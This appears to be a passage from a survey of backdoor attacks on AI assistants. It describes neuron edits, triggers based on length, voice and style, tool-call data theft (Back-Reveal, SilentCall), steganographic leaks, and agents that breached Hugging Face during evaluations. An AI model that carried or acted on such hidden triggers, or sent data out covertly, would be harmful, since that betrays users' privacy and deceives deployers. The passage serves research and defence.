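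Suppose an edited neuron raises the score of its token by 40 points per unit of activation. On ordinary text its activation might be 0.001, which adds 0.04 points and almost never changes the model's choice. After the trigger its activation might be 1, which adds 40 points and puts the token ahead of every other. One neuron is enough for one token, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons, each responding to the trigger and to the part of the command already written. A short command can do great damage because it can download a longer program.

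Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last such layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model for command-line work. They used 23 recorded examples, only seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was more resistant. Editing six of its neurons gave a success rate of 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

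The tests produced no false activations. For one trigger, there were none in 2,169 untriggered cases, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (3 ÷ 2,169). A busy assistant could misfire often at that rate, although the true rate may be far lower.

The edited versions of Qwen completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks where the original completed 41, although Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks. With one attempt per task, the difference could easily be chance, but the result doesn't prove that performance was unchanged. The attack also depends on the software around the model, because each agent framework expects commands in its own format. An attacker who doesn't know which framework the model will run in has to train one edit to cover many formats. In the researchers' tests, such an edit succeeded 75% and 26% of the time on two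 frameworks it had been trained for, and 40% of the time on one it had not.

The researchers measured the headline rates on recorded contexts by checking whether the model predicted the command, and their main tests used a harmless command that printed a message. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the software company Exabeam, accepts that the research is a reason to prepare but says its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

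However, such an attack may now require less skill. According to Zeng and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on the related task of writing a backdoor into a classifier's weights from a plain-language description, without running the classifier or seeing any training examples.

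An attacker still needs write access to the weights. Anyone can edit a copy of an open-weight model and republish it. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the model GPT-J-6B to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models; the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks (Zeng et al.). Fewer people can tamper with a model whose weights a company keeps private, but an employee could still do it, as could an outsider who has broken into an account, a development pipeline or a storage system.

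A break-in at a public hub could have wider effects because many deployers download the same files. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its own agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They cite it as an example of agents causing a security incident, not as a case of altered models. To plant a backdoor through a hub, an intruder would have to overwrite a published model, and deployers would have to download the changed version. A digital signature from the original publisher would expose changes made after signing but not an insider's earlier changes, which might be found by comparing the weights with an earlier trusted copy.

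### Custom assistants with hidden instructions

Some platforms let people build a custom assistant by writing instructions for a shared model, then offer the assistant to others. The builder can hide a conditional rule in those instructions. For example, a travel assistant might give balanced advice unless a user mentions a honeymoon, and then steer that user towards one hotel. Researchers call this an instruction backdoor, although it falls outside the stricter definition used here.

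The builder needs only control of the assistant's instructions, not training data, computing power or access to the model's weights. The builder is a kind of deployer, but the platform may keep users' conversations private from builders. In that case, a hidden rule in the instructions that sends information out through a connected tool would give the builder conversation content that the platform was meant to withhold.

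Users see the assistant's name and description but usually not its instructions. The platform operator can read the instructions, and once it finds a suspicious rule in one custom assistant, it can search all the others for it, which is much easier than searching weights. But a builder can publish harmless instructions, pass any review and change them later. The rule depends on a model that someone else trained and may update, so it can stop working without warning if a new version refuses to follow it.

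## Triggers that ordinary use can set off

The attacker chooses the trigger when planting the backdoor, and that choice largely determines whose data is at risk. A backdoor that only the attacker knows how to activate may never affect most users of the assistant, but one that ordinary use activates puts those users' data at risk.

### Who supplies the trigger

Many experiments use a secret string, such as the meaningless token "cf", as the trigger. Hardly anyone types "cf" by accident, so the attacker or a colluding user has to supply it, usually in a session that contains nobody else's private data.

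When a victim's input contains the trigger, it exposes the victim's data, and the attacker needs no access to the deployed assistant. Even an internal assistant that outsiders can't contact is at risk if it can send data out.

| Trigger | Who or what supplies it | What the attacker does after deployment | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string | The attacker or a colluding user | Types it, or puts it in a document the assistant will read | The string may look odd, and typing it exposes only one session |
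| Topic | The victim | Nothing | Guessing what victims will discuss |
| Writing style | The victim, or the attacker in an email or support ticket | Nothing, or sends a message | Everyday styles may activate the backdoor too often |
| Date or event | The calendar, or something the deployer does | Nothing | Many deployments may misbehave at the same time |
| Speaker's voice | The victim | Nothing | Getting recordings, and avoiding similar voices |
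| Conversation length | The victim and the assistant together | Nothing | No way to choose particular victims |

Topic triggers let an attacker target a certain kind of victim, as Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal attack does. Date triggers work because the surrounding software often puts the current date in the context. The "Sleeper Agents" models responded to the year, and Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus technique can also use a date. A deployer who tests a model with a date trigger before the chosen date will see nothing wrong. A deployer can also activate a backdoor by fine-tuning the model, and *You Are the Trigger* cites one that works this way.

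An attacker who relies on ordinary use to trigger a backdoor doesn't need access to the assistant, but gives up control over how often the backdoor activates. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and the planted behaviour appears in 90% of those that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one conversation in 1,000, there will be nine leaks a week, which may escape notice. With a trigger that occurs in one conversation in five, there will be 1,800, and somebody will probably notice how many emails the assistant is sending.

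### Writing styles and everyday words

A writing style can act as a trigger without any particular word or phrase. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, tested six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. In their hypothetical scenario, a company uses a backdoored model to draft replies to support tickets. The attacker sends a ticket in the chosen style, and the model adds the attacker's link to its draft, which staff may then reuse for other customers.

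They fine-tuned four open-weight models on general instructions and tested them on 200 support tickets, a task the backdoor's training data had not covered. Text in the style of the King James Bible activated the backdoor at least 97% of the time, with a false activation rate of at most 2.5%. Few customers write this way, so the trigger is useful mainly to an attacker who can submit tickets.

Two of the other styles are closer to what real customers write. The informal style worked on 81.5% to 92% of triggered tickets and misfired on 2% to 9.5% of the others. The legal style worked about as well but misfired on 11% to 16.5% of ordinary tickets in three models and on 73.5% in the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker who wants victims to set off the backdoor would count some of these misfires as successes, but a model that adds a strange link to most of its replies will not stay in service for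 long. The legal style's resemblance to real customers' writing can't fully explain the misfires, because an arbitrary fixed sentence also had a misfire rate of 36.5% on the same Llama model.

In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues used everyday chat expressions such as "thx" and "??" as triggers. A single "thx" is too common to be a selective trigger, so their main attack required a trigger in each of several messages. With 2% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded at least 96% of the time on four older models. In their scenario the attacker types the triggers, but a user who habitually writes these expressions could produce the same pattern by accident, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

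An attacker can also plant several triggers in one model. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 to 3 billion parameters with three names as triggers, each in 150 poisoned examples. Each name worked about as well as when it was the only trigger, to within two percentage points. Having more triggers makes it more likely that a victim will set one off by accident. If three independent triggers each occur in 2% of conversations, at least one occurs in about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³).

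Triggers that the model represents in similar ways also strengthen each other. A Llama model trained with "James Bond" as its only trigger gave the attacker's label for 86.8% of inputs containing the full name, but only 43.7% when 20 other words separated "James" from "Bond". When Sivapiromrat and colleagues added similar two-word triggers to the training data, the rate with the 20-word gap rose to 86.4%. The model gave the wrong label about 20% of the time even without a trigger, so the original 43.7% was already partly a backdoor effect. Someone writing about a colleague called James and a government bond might therefore set off such a backdoor, and deleting the exact phrase from incoming text would not prevent it. These were classification tasks, and it is unclear whether near matches would set off a more complicated behaviour, such as leaking data, as easily.

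### How a transformer can sense length

Every trigger described so far depends on the words in the context. MetaBackdoor, which Wen and colleagues published in May 2026, responds instead to the number of tokens, regardless of their content. This is possible because of how language models represent word order.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. For each token, attention scores the other tokens available to it and uses those scores to set how much information to take from each. The basic operation ignores order, so the model needs a separate signal for position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

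Many open-weight models use rotary positional embeddings, or RoPE. Attention compares two lists of numbers, one for the token that is looking and one for the token it looks at. RoPE treats pairs of these numbers as arrows in a plane and rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If two arrows of length 1 start out pointing the same way, and their tokens are at positions *m* and *n*, the score after rotation is

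cos((*m* − *n*)*θ*),

where *θ* is the rotation per position. With *θ* = 1°, tokens 30 positions apart score 0.87 and tokens 90 positions apart score 0. A real model uses many values of *θ* at once, which lets it distinguish both short and long distances.

The attention score depends only on the distance between the tokens. The last token can attend at most 49 positions back in a 50-token input, and 99 in a 100-token input. The scores therefore carry information about input length even in a model without a backdoor. The attacker only needs training examples that link that information to a new behaviour.

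Wen and colleagues tested this explanation on a version of Gemma-3-4B that had learned to label any news text of at least 90 tokens as "World". They gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate the backdoor, and changed only the position numbers the model received. The middle columns of the table show what each change does to a 50-token text.

| Change to the positions | Positions in a 50-token text | Greatest distance | Texts labelled "World" |
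|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 … 49 | 49 | 24.2% |
| Add 80 to each | 80, 81, 82 … 129 | 49 | 24.2% |
| Double the spacing | 0, 2, 4 … 98 | 98 | 81.7% |
| Triple the spacing | 0, 3, 6 … 147 | 147 | 100% |

The 24.2% in the first two rows is close to the share of texts that belong under "World". Moving the whole text to later positions had no effect, because the distances between tokens stayed the same. Widening the spacing activated the backdoor even though the text was still short. At double spacing, texts of fewer than 46 tokens still span less than a normal 90-token text, which may be why the rate did not reach 100%.

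In another test, adding 50 blank tokens that were masked from attention did not change the results. This rules out the physical size of the input as the signal.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using a model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score for a clean model fell to 0.90 by layer 34, as the model concentrated on the topic of the text. For the backdoored model, the score stayed at 1.0 through the last layer. Poisoning had taught the model to keep information that it would otherwise have partly discarded.

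### Threshold, band and exact triggers

If *L*(*x*) is the number of tokens in the input *x*, a length trigger can take three forms:

- a threshold trigger, *L*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, activates at length *τ* and above;
- a band trigger, *τ*₁ ≤ *L*(*x*) ≤ *τ*₂, activates between two lengths;
- an exact trigger, *L*(*x*) = *τ*, activates at one length only.

A token-count threshold suits an attack on unsuspecting users, because a growing conversation will eventually cross it. A trigger that requires an exact count suits a colluding user, who can add or remove words until the count is right. That user needs to know how the model divides text into tokens and how much text the deployer's software adds, while a threshold trigger still works despite small errors in either.

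In classification tests, all three forms succeeded more than 96% of the time on every model. In a separate test of models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, the success rate stayed close to 100%. With only 90 poisoned examples, about 3% of the total when added to the usual 3,000 clean ones, the average success rate was 91.43%, give or take 8.49 points. A backdoor that leaks data might need more examples than this one, which only outputs one fixed label.

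A trigger set to an exact length also activates some of the time at neighbouring lengths, because RoPE changes gradually from one position to the next. Training with more examples near the boundary makes the cut-off sharper but can lower the peak success rate.

Clean data also contradicts a length trigger more often than a rare-word trigger. The clean restaurant reviews never contained "heron", so they didn't contradict the attacker's rule, but ordinary training data contains many long texts with honest answers. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such texts, the success rate fell to 78.12% for the exact trigger and 86.71% for the band, but was still 94.90% for the threshold. Their usual training set had 300 poisoned examples, so the attacker's long texts probably still outnumbered the honest ones. A company that fine-tunes on thousands of long conversations would provide far more counterexamples.

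An attacker can also design a backdoor that requires both a secret string and a minimum length. In a first attempt, the model responded mostly to the string, because a distinctive token is easier to learn than length. Changing the mix of training examples made it respond only when both conditions held. Such a backdoor is harder to set off by accident, but someone still has to supply the string.

### Leaking the system prompt

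Wen and colleagues tested whether input length could trigger a leak by training a model to reveal its system prompt when the input reached 64 tokens. The poisoned examples used ten common system prompts, none of which appeared in the tests. The model revealed the exact prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. Whenever it started to reveal a prompt, it copied the prompt correctly.

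Once the input was long enough, the model also usually copied system prompts made of random letters and digits. It could not have memorised these strings, so it must have learned a general rule for copying whatever system prompt is in the context.

A colluding user could set off this leak by asking a longer question. A threshold of 64 tokens, about 50 English words, is convenient for an experiment but would be a poor choice for a real attack, because many innocent customers would also receive the system prompt and some would report it. An attacker would probably choose a higher threshold or a narrow range of lengths.

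### When a conversation grows into the trigger

For the attack on an unsuspecting user, Wen and colleagues trained a model so that, once a conversation became long enough, it would output a tool call to email the conversation history to a fixed address. They then simulated ordinary multi-turn conversations, without a secret word or other help from the attacker.

| Conversation length | Trials | Email call produced | Call contained the history |
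|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| Above 700 tokens | 32 | 78.1% | 75% |

The steep rise is good evidence that the length of a normal conversation can activate a backdoor, but the exact rates are much less certain. In the longest group, the backdoor activated in 24 of 32 trials (75%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 87%. It activated once in the 100 short conversations, which is compatible with a false activation rate between about 0.2% and 5.4%.

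The researchers also defined a correct leak generously, comparing only the first 30 tokens of the email with the real history. That is about 4% of a 700-token conversation, so an email could count as a success even if the model invented or left out much of the rest. They measured only whether the model generated the call, not whether software would run it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* warns that a compromised model could send out customer data and internal documents in this way. The experiment supports the first step, but theft would also require a connected email tool and permission to write to a stranger without the user's approval.

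An attacker would also have trouble choosing the threshold, because they usually have to set it before knowing how much text the deployer's software will add or delete. Seven hundred tokens are roughly 500 words. If the deployer's system prompt and retrieved documents alone exceed that, the backdoor will be active from the first message and is likely to show up in testing. If the software deletes old messages to save space, a conversation may never reach a higher threshold.

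All these experiments used small open-weight models of at most 12 billion parameters. Larger models have the same positional signal, but nobody has shown that a length trigger would survive the much longer and more varied training of a leading commercial assistant.

### What fine-tuning does to a length trigger

Fine-tuning the model on a deployer's own data may not remove the backdoor. Wen and colleagues used poisoned coding examples to make a model leak its system prompt when triggered, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. It still leaked the prompt in about 40% of triggered cases. Its accuracy on news was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so a normal test of the new task would not have revealed the problem.

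The deployer had unknowingly weakened the backdoor, perhaps because some of the news articles were long enough to contradict the attacker's rule. A dataset with more long texts might have weakened it further, but the experiment covered only one unrelated task.

### A voice as the trigger

Length triggers affect anyone who talks for long enough, but a voice trigger can single out one person. *You Are the Trigger*, by researchers at Imperial College London, describes backdoors in speech models that transcribe most people correctly but misbehave when a chosen person speaks. Many voice assistants use a speech model to turn speech into text for a language model. The transcript doesn't show who spoke, so anyone who inspects only the text will not find the trigger.

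The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning and about two minutes of the target's recorded speech. The Imperial College researchers added 18 minutes of synthetic speech in a clone of the target's voice. They first trained the model to tell speakers apart, then to produce the planted output for the target while transcribing other speakers normally. The first stage makes speaker identity prominent in the model's internal activations, although transcription hardly needs it. As with length, the trigger is information that the model can extract from its input but would normally make little use of.

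A version of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper-medium, backdoored to target the actor Judi Dench, replaced the speaker's words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of new recordings of her and 1.7% of recordings of other people. In the same test, a backdoored version of Nvidia's Parakeet model did this in 97.0% of recordings of Dench and none of other people.

The attack succeeded less often with other targets. On Whisper-medium, the success rate was 49.9% for Dev Patel, 53.2% for Naomi Watts, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling and 67.7% for Michael Sheen. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points for Patel. The backdoor aimed at Watts was also triggered by 10.9% of recordings from the 16 people whose voices most resembled hers. Limiting Dench's recordings to telephone frequencies lowered the average success rate for her voice to 53.2%, with very large variation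 between runs.

A subtler version of the attack added or removed a "not" in what Dench said. It worked on 35% of suitable recordings, compared with 3.4% for an untouched model. A reader could easily mistake the change for an ordinary transcription error.

The researchers also trained Whisper-medium to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer when transcribing Dench's speech, and it did so 93.2% of the time. They passed these transcripts to assistants based on GPT-4o and three Claude models, which had access to a simulated bank. When the transcript included the request, the assistants made the transfer between 47.9% and 82.3% of the time, depending on the model. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate that 45% to 77% of Dench's recordings would lead to a transfer.

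The language models in this test had no backdoor. They received the request as part of the user's own message, with nothing obvious to mark it as suspicious. A deployer could therefore choose a trustworthy language model and still be exposed through the speech model that supplies its input. None of the tests involved stealing data, but a request to forward a private document could reach the assistant the same way.

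Routine fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely. The attack's success rate fell from 55.4% to at most 2.3% for Patel and from 66.4% to zero for Watts, even when the clean data did not include their voices. The attack therefore mainly endangers deployers who use someone else's fine-tuned speech model without training it further. They might still notice a loss of quality, since the tampered Whisper made nearly twice as many mistakes as the original on one standard test, according to Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*.

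Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which processes speech and generates answers in a single model, kept more of its backdoor. Fine-tuning on one clean dataset reduced the average success rate for Patel and Watts only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning on a second dataset almost eliminated the backdoor for Patel without using his voice, but for Watts the rate was still 30.2% until the researchers added recordings of her. A deployer who doesn't know the target can't know whose voice to include.

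## How private data leaves a backdoored assistant

Once a backdoor is activated, the assistant can leak private data to an attacker in three ways. It can show the data in an answer to a colluding user. It can output a tool call that sends the data to the attacker. It can also hide the data in ordinary text, such as a report or an email reply, which the victim then publishes or sends.

| Exit | What the attacker needs after deployment | What the deployment must allow | How much data can leave |
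|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a colluding user | An account on the assistant | Confidential data in that user's context | Whole documents |
| Tool call | A server or mailbox that receives the data | Access to private data and a route out, with no human approval of each request | Whatever the tools can read |
| Text the victim publishes | A copy of the text | Publication of the model's wording almost unchanged | In experiments, about four letters per 25 words |

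### Answers to a colluding user

A clinic's assistant may have a patient's record in its context and still refuse to give the patient's address to someone else. A backdoor can remove that refusal for a user who knows the trigger. In *Data Stealing Attacks against Large Language Models via Backdooring*, He, Hou and colleagues (2024) built such backdoors into customised versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The trigger was a short meaningless string in either the user's question or the system prompt. The models gave the correct ID number, address or name in 87% to 92.5% of tests with the string, compared with 1% to 6% without it. Clean versions of the same models did so in less than 2% of tests.

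PLeak, an existing method of getting an unmodified model to reveal its prompt, obtained the same kinds of data in 62.5% to 78.3% of tests. Compared with PLeak, the backdoor raises a colluding user's success rate by only 9 to 26 percentage points. The gain would be larger on a model that resists PLeak, if the backdoor still worked on that model.

A trigger string in a user's question activates the backdoor only for that user. If the string is in the system prompt instead, it is in every user's context, so anyone who asked for a patient's address would get it, and an honest user could easily come across the leak.

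He, Hou and colleagues also tried to extract whole passages, using news articles and medical cases. They had GPT-4 rate how closely each stolen text matched the original in meaning, from 0 to 5. The backdoored models averaged 3.95 to 4.45 with the trigger and 2.09 to 2.40 without it. A model therefore scores about 2 even when it leaks nothing in particular, and the backdoor adds roughly two points. Because these ratings measure similarity in meaning, they are weaker evidence of exact copying than the word-for-word system prompts that Wen and colleagues extracted with a length trigger.

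When an answer contains private data, the attacker can read the data immediately, and only the answer's length limits how much it can contain. The data can come from the context or from text the model learned during fine-tuning. But the deployer's logs will contain the same answer in plain language, and a simple search of outgoing answers for the system prompt or patient numbers could find it.

### Back-Reveal: theft through a tool call

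A backdoored assistant that can call tools can leak private data without an accomplice in the conversation. Wen and colleagues showed that a long conversation could make a model output an email containing the conversation history. Zhang and Pei studied this route in the most detail with their attack, Back-Reveal, which requires an assistant with both session memory and open web access. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model, and a deployer connects it to those tools.

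Suppose a woman has used such an assistant for months and now asks about a drug prescribed for her mother's dementia. The drug's name and a related phrase in her question form the trigger. The model calls session memory, as it might for any personal question. It then outputs an ordinary web search, along with a request that sends what the memory returned to the attacker's server. The model uses the search results to write a helpful answer, which is all the woman sees.

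Zhang and Pei built versions for three groups of users: people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, livestreamers, and students of AI. Each group has vocabulary that other people seldom use. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and tested each combination of model and group on 1,000 queries containing the trigger. To test for false activations, they used 5,000 general questions and instructions from a public dataset.

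| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% to 96.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% to 98.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9% to 98.8% | 0.1% |

The ranges cover all three models and, for the success rate, all three groups. The attack worked slightly more reliably on larger models, by a point or two. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, each backdoored model scored about 0.07 points (0.9%) below the original. Scores varied by 0.03 to 0.06 points between runs, so a deployer who compared the two models on this benchmark would see almost no difference.

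Zhang and Pei counted a test as a success if the model output a call to session memory followed by a request to the attacker's address. Success did not require the data in the request to match the data in memory, so a request with errors would still count. They ran the calls in an isolated test environment with invented users. In a real deployment, permission checks could block some of these calls.

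The reported false activation rates may also underestimate the rates in some deployments. General questions are an easy test because they rarely mention dementia drugs. An assistant for pharmacists would receive many questions that contain part of the trigger, and the experiments do not show how often those would activate the backdoor.

The attack also used far more poisoned data than most of the attacks in earlier sections. Zhang and Pei generated 125,000 triggered examples for each group of users, and training took about eight hours per model on four data-centre GPUs. An attacker who publishes a model can easily do this, but the results provide little evidence about whether someone could plant the same behaviour by slipping a few hundred examples into another organisation's dataset.

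Filters that inspect retrieved text did not stop the attack. Zhang and Pei argue that deployers need controls on outgoing requests and tool calls instead, but did not test any.

### How many leaks to expect

Suppose a deployer unknowingly uses a Back-Reveal model with a two-word trigger, and the assistant answers 10,000 queries a day. If 2% of the queries contain the trigger, the average success rate of 97% for triggers of two or three words and a false activation rate of 0.3% give

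- 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.97 = 194 intended leaks a day;
- 10,000 × 0.98 × 0.003 ≈ 29 accidental leaks a day.

The accidental leaks harm their victims just as much, because the model sends their stored data to the same server. They make up 13% of the total here, but their share depends heavily on how common the trigger is. If *q* is the share of queries that contain it, the two kinds of leak are equal when

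0.97*q* = 0.003(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* ≈ 0.31%. In an assistant for the general public, a dementia drug might well come up less often than that. With 10 triggered queries a day instead of 200, there would be about 10 intended leaks and 30 accidental ones, so most victims would be people the attacker never chose.

A three-word trigger would reduce the accidental leaks to between 10 and 20 a day, and probably the intended ones too.

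These counts hold only if every user has something in session memory and the software runs every request. If only a quarter of sessions met both conditions, the original 194 and 29 would fall to about 49 and 7. The counts are also of leaks rather than people, so someone who asks five questions about the same drug may account for five leaks.

### Theft over several turns

The attacker's server can send back a reply that looks like a search result. Zhang and Pei point out that this reply can influence what the assistant asks next, so the attack may obtain facts the user had not yet disclosed. In their example, the assistant asks a caregiver where she lives and what insurance her mother has, and later asks about her working hours, her email address, and her family's finances and legal arrangements. Each question would be reasonable from an assistant without a backdoor. The reply can also contain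 trigger words, which keep the backdoor active when the user's next message has none.

For the examples, GPT-5 played the user. The headline figure for this part of the attack, about 7.8 personal details after five turns, comes from a calculation. It starts with an invented profile of ten details, such as name, age and location, and assumes that each successful turn leaks two new ones. The chance of success on one turn is

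*p* = *c* × 0.97 × *d*,

where 0.97 is the average activation rate, *d* is the share of the attacker's replies that get through the filters, and *c* is the chance that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists. With the stricter of the two filters *d* is 0.812, so a fully cooperative user, with *c* = 1, gives *p* ≈ 0.788.

If the turns are independent, five turns leak 2 × 5 × 0.788 ≈ 7.9 details on average, which is close to the stated 7.8. But the formula that Zhang and Pei print is

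expected leak ≈ min(2(*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵀ), 10),

where *T* is the number of turns. For five turns this gives only 5.2. The term *p*³, for example, is the chance that the first three turns all succeed, so the formula describes an attack that ends at its first failure. The table compares both calculations with the published figures.

| Chance that the user continues (*c*) | Published figure | Independent turns | Printed formula |
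|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Neither calculation reproduces the whole column of published figures, and the appendix on limitations does not resolve the discrepancy. For a fully cooperative user, the number of details leaked therefore probably lies between 5.2 and 7.9. This range assumes, as the published estimate does, that every turn has the same independent chance of success. According to the appendix, real turns may depend on each other. If the attacker's reply fails to arrive, for instance, the next turn may lack the words that would have reactivated the backdoor.

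Zhang and Pei call their estimate an upper bound, because real users may refuse to answer, change the subject or leave. The activation rate may also fall as a conversation gets longer. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, found that triggers persisted across steps in 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks on tools and 78% of attacks on memory when the agent used a GPT-based model. These percentages cannot simply replace Back-Reveal's 97%, because the attacks and the measure are different, but they are a reason to doubt that the 97% rate holds over successive turns.

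The estimate may be too low for long-standing users, because it assumes that session memory contains only two details when the attack begins. A person who has used the assistant for a year may already have most of the profile in memory. A single successful turn could then leak far more than two details, even if the user answers no follow-up questions.

### Other thefts through tools

Several other projects in 2026 used tool calls to steal passwords and access keys. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) compare them with Back-Reveal in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. SilentCall, by Pallakonda and colleagues, is triggered when the system date reaches a chosen year. The model then makes an extra tool call that sends out credentials, alongside the legitimate call. It made the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in the visible answer. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, spent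 less than $50 training a model that made a coding agent send out the credentials in a project's files. The company reported that the trigger phrase always worked and that clean prompts never set off the behaviour.

Back-Reveal is the more relevant attack for an assistant that mainly holds personal information, because nobody can cancel a leaked diagnosis or home address the way a deployer can cancel a stolen access key. But a stolen key to a clinic's database could also expose every patient's personal information until someone cancels it.

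All these attacks need a way to send data out of the deployment. Haryati and Zychlinski judge that blocking ordinary web connections would stop Back-Reveal, SilentCall and ProjectDiscovery's attack, although they inferred this from the published descriptions without testing it. Their own backdoored model sent a secret out of a test environment that blocked such connections, so an assistant without web access may still be able to leak data.

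### Secrets concealed in published text

Even a model with no network access can leak data if people publish what it writes. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) describes institutions that run models on isolated servers to keep sensitive data inside. If such an institution uses a compromised model to write public statements, its own staff can leak the data by publishing them.

The technique is steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Suppose "a", "big" and "boat" each stand for 0, and "the", "large" and "ship" each stand for 1. A brochure that mentions "the big ship" then contains the message 101, and "a large boat" contains 010. Both phrases read naturally, so a reader who does not know the code has no reason to suspect them.

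In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, to hide a secret in the text they write. They divided the models' whole vocabulary into two groups of tokens and trained the models to choose each token from the group that matches the next bit of the secret. In the paper's scenario, a company downloads such a model to write reports or answer emails, and the attacker only has to read the results. The models encode a string that follows a label such as "Key", so the labelled secret itself acts as the trigger.

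Dividing the vocabulary into 2ⁿ groups would let each token carry *n* bits, but as *n* grows, the model would have fewer words to choose from at each step and its writing would suffer. With two groups, each token carries one bit. The secrets in the main tests were four lower-case letters, with each letter encoded in 8 bits, so each secret took 32 tokens, or about 25 English words. There are only 26⁴ = 456,976 such secrets, so each holds log₂(456,976) ≈ 18.8 bits of information. A ten-digit phone number in the same encoding would need 80 bits, more than the 64 bits of the longest secret tested.

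Meier and colleagues assess the attack using seven conditions in three groups: adoptability (whether a victim will use the model), effectiveness (what it can transmit), and resilience (whether the channel survives changes).

| Group | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoptability | Normality: the model runs like any other | It needs no special software |
| Adoptability | Usefulness: it still does its job | Almost no loss for Llama on two of five benchmarks; losses of up to 55.3% for Ministral on a test of precise instructions |
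| Adoptability | Imperceptibility: readers notice nothing | Annotators classified about 80% of single texts correctly |
| Effectiveness | Throughput: how much it transmits reliably | One bit per token, with 92% to 99% of bits correct for 32-bit secrets after full fine-tuning |
| Effectiveness | Flexibility: it handles other secrets and positions | Correct bits fell from 96% to 71% when long text surrounded the secret |
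| Resilience | Persistency: it survives further training | 7,000 clean examples reduced it to chance |
| Resilience | Robustness: it survives edits to the text | Later parts of the text still gave 80% to 98% of bits correctly; no test used paraphrased text |

Meier and colleagues' summary reports that the attack is 87% accurate on held-out prompts. In the detailed results, that figure comes from tests that combined new secrets with requests seen in training, in which Llama transmitted the complete secret 87.4% of the time. When the requests were also new, the rate was 56.1%. Ministral's rates were 78.0% and 59.7%, respectively.

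The share of correct bits is much higher than these rates because one wrong bit makes the whole secret wrong. If 99.2% of bits are correct and errors are independent, all 32 are right only 0.992³² ≈ 77% of the time. Llama recovered the whole secret more often than that, which suggests that its errors tended to occur together. An attacker who obtains several texts containing the same secret can also take a majority vote on each bit. With three texts, this recovered the complete secret 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers fine-tuned it. These results are again for familiar requests.

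Long surrounding text is a bigger problem for the attacker. Random guessing gets half the bits right, so 71% accuracy is well short of reliable transmission. If the errors were independent, even ideal error correction could transmit at most about 0.13 bits per token, so 32 bits would take at least 240 tokens. Real confidential documents are long and seldom label their secrets. Meier and colleagues had not trained the models on secrets inside long text, and they expect more varied training would help.

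The paper also claims that the models can evade human detection, but the evidence is weak. Half of the 200 texts shown one at a time came from compromised models, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A majority vote of three annotators reached 79% for Llama and 80% for Ministral. When the annotators saw a clean and a compromised text side by side, they identified the compromised one 91% of the time for Llama and 86% for Ministral. Odd spelling and capitalization often revealed the compromised text, because the natural token was in the wrong group. However, the annotators knew that some texts were compromised, and an ordinary reader would be less suspicious.

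Later work suggests that some of these weaknesses can be avoided. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained models on a mixture of concealed messages, mathematics and general instructions, and reports that the models kept their general ability on prompts without a secret. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* proves mathematically that text can conceal large amounts of data while the usual statistical measures of a fine-tuned model stay within their normal range. A deployer who monitors only those measures could therefore miss the change.

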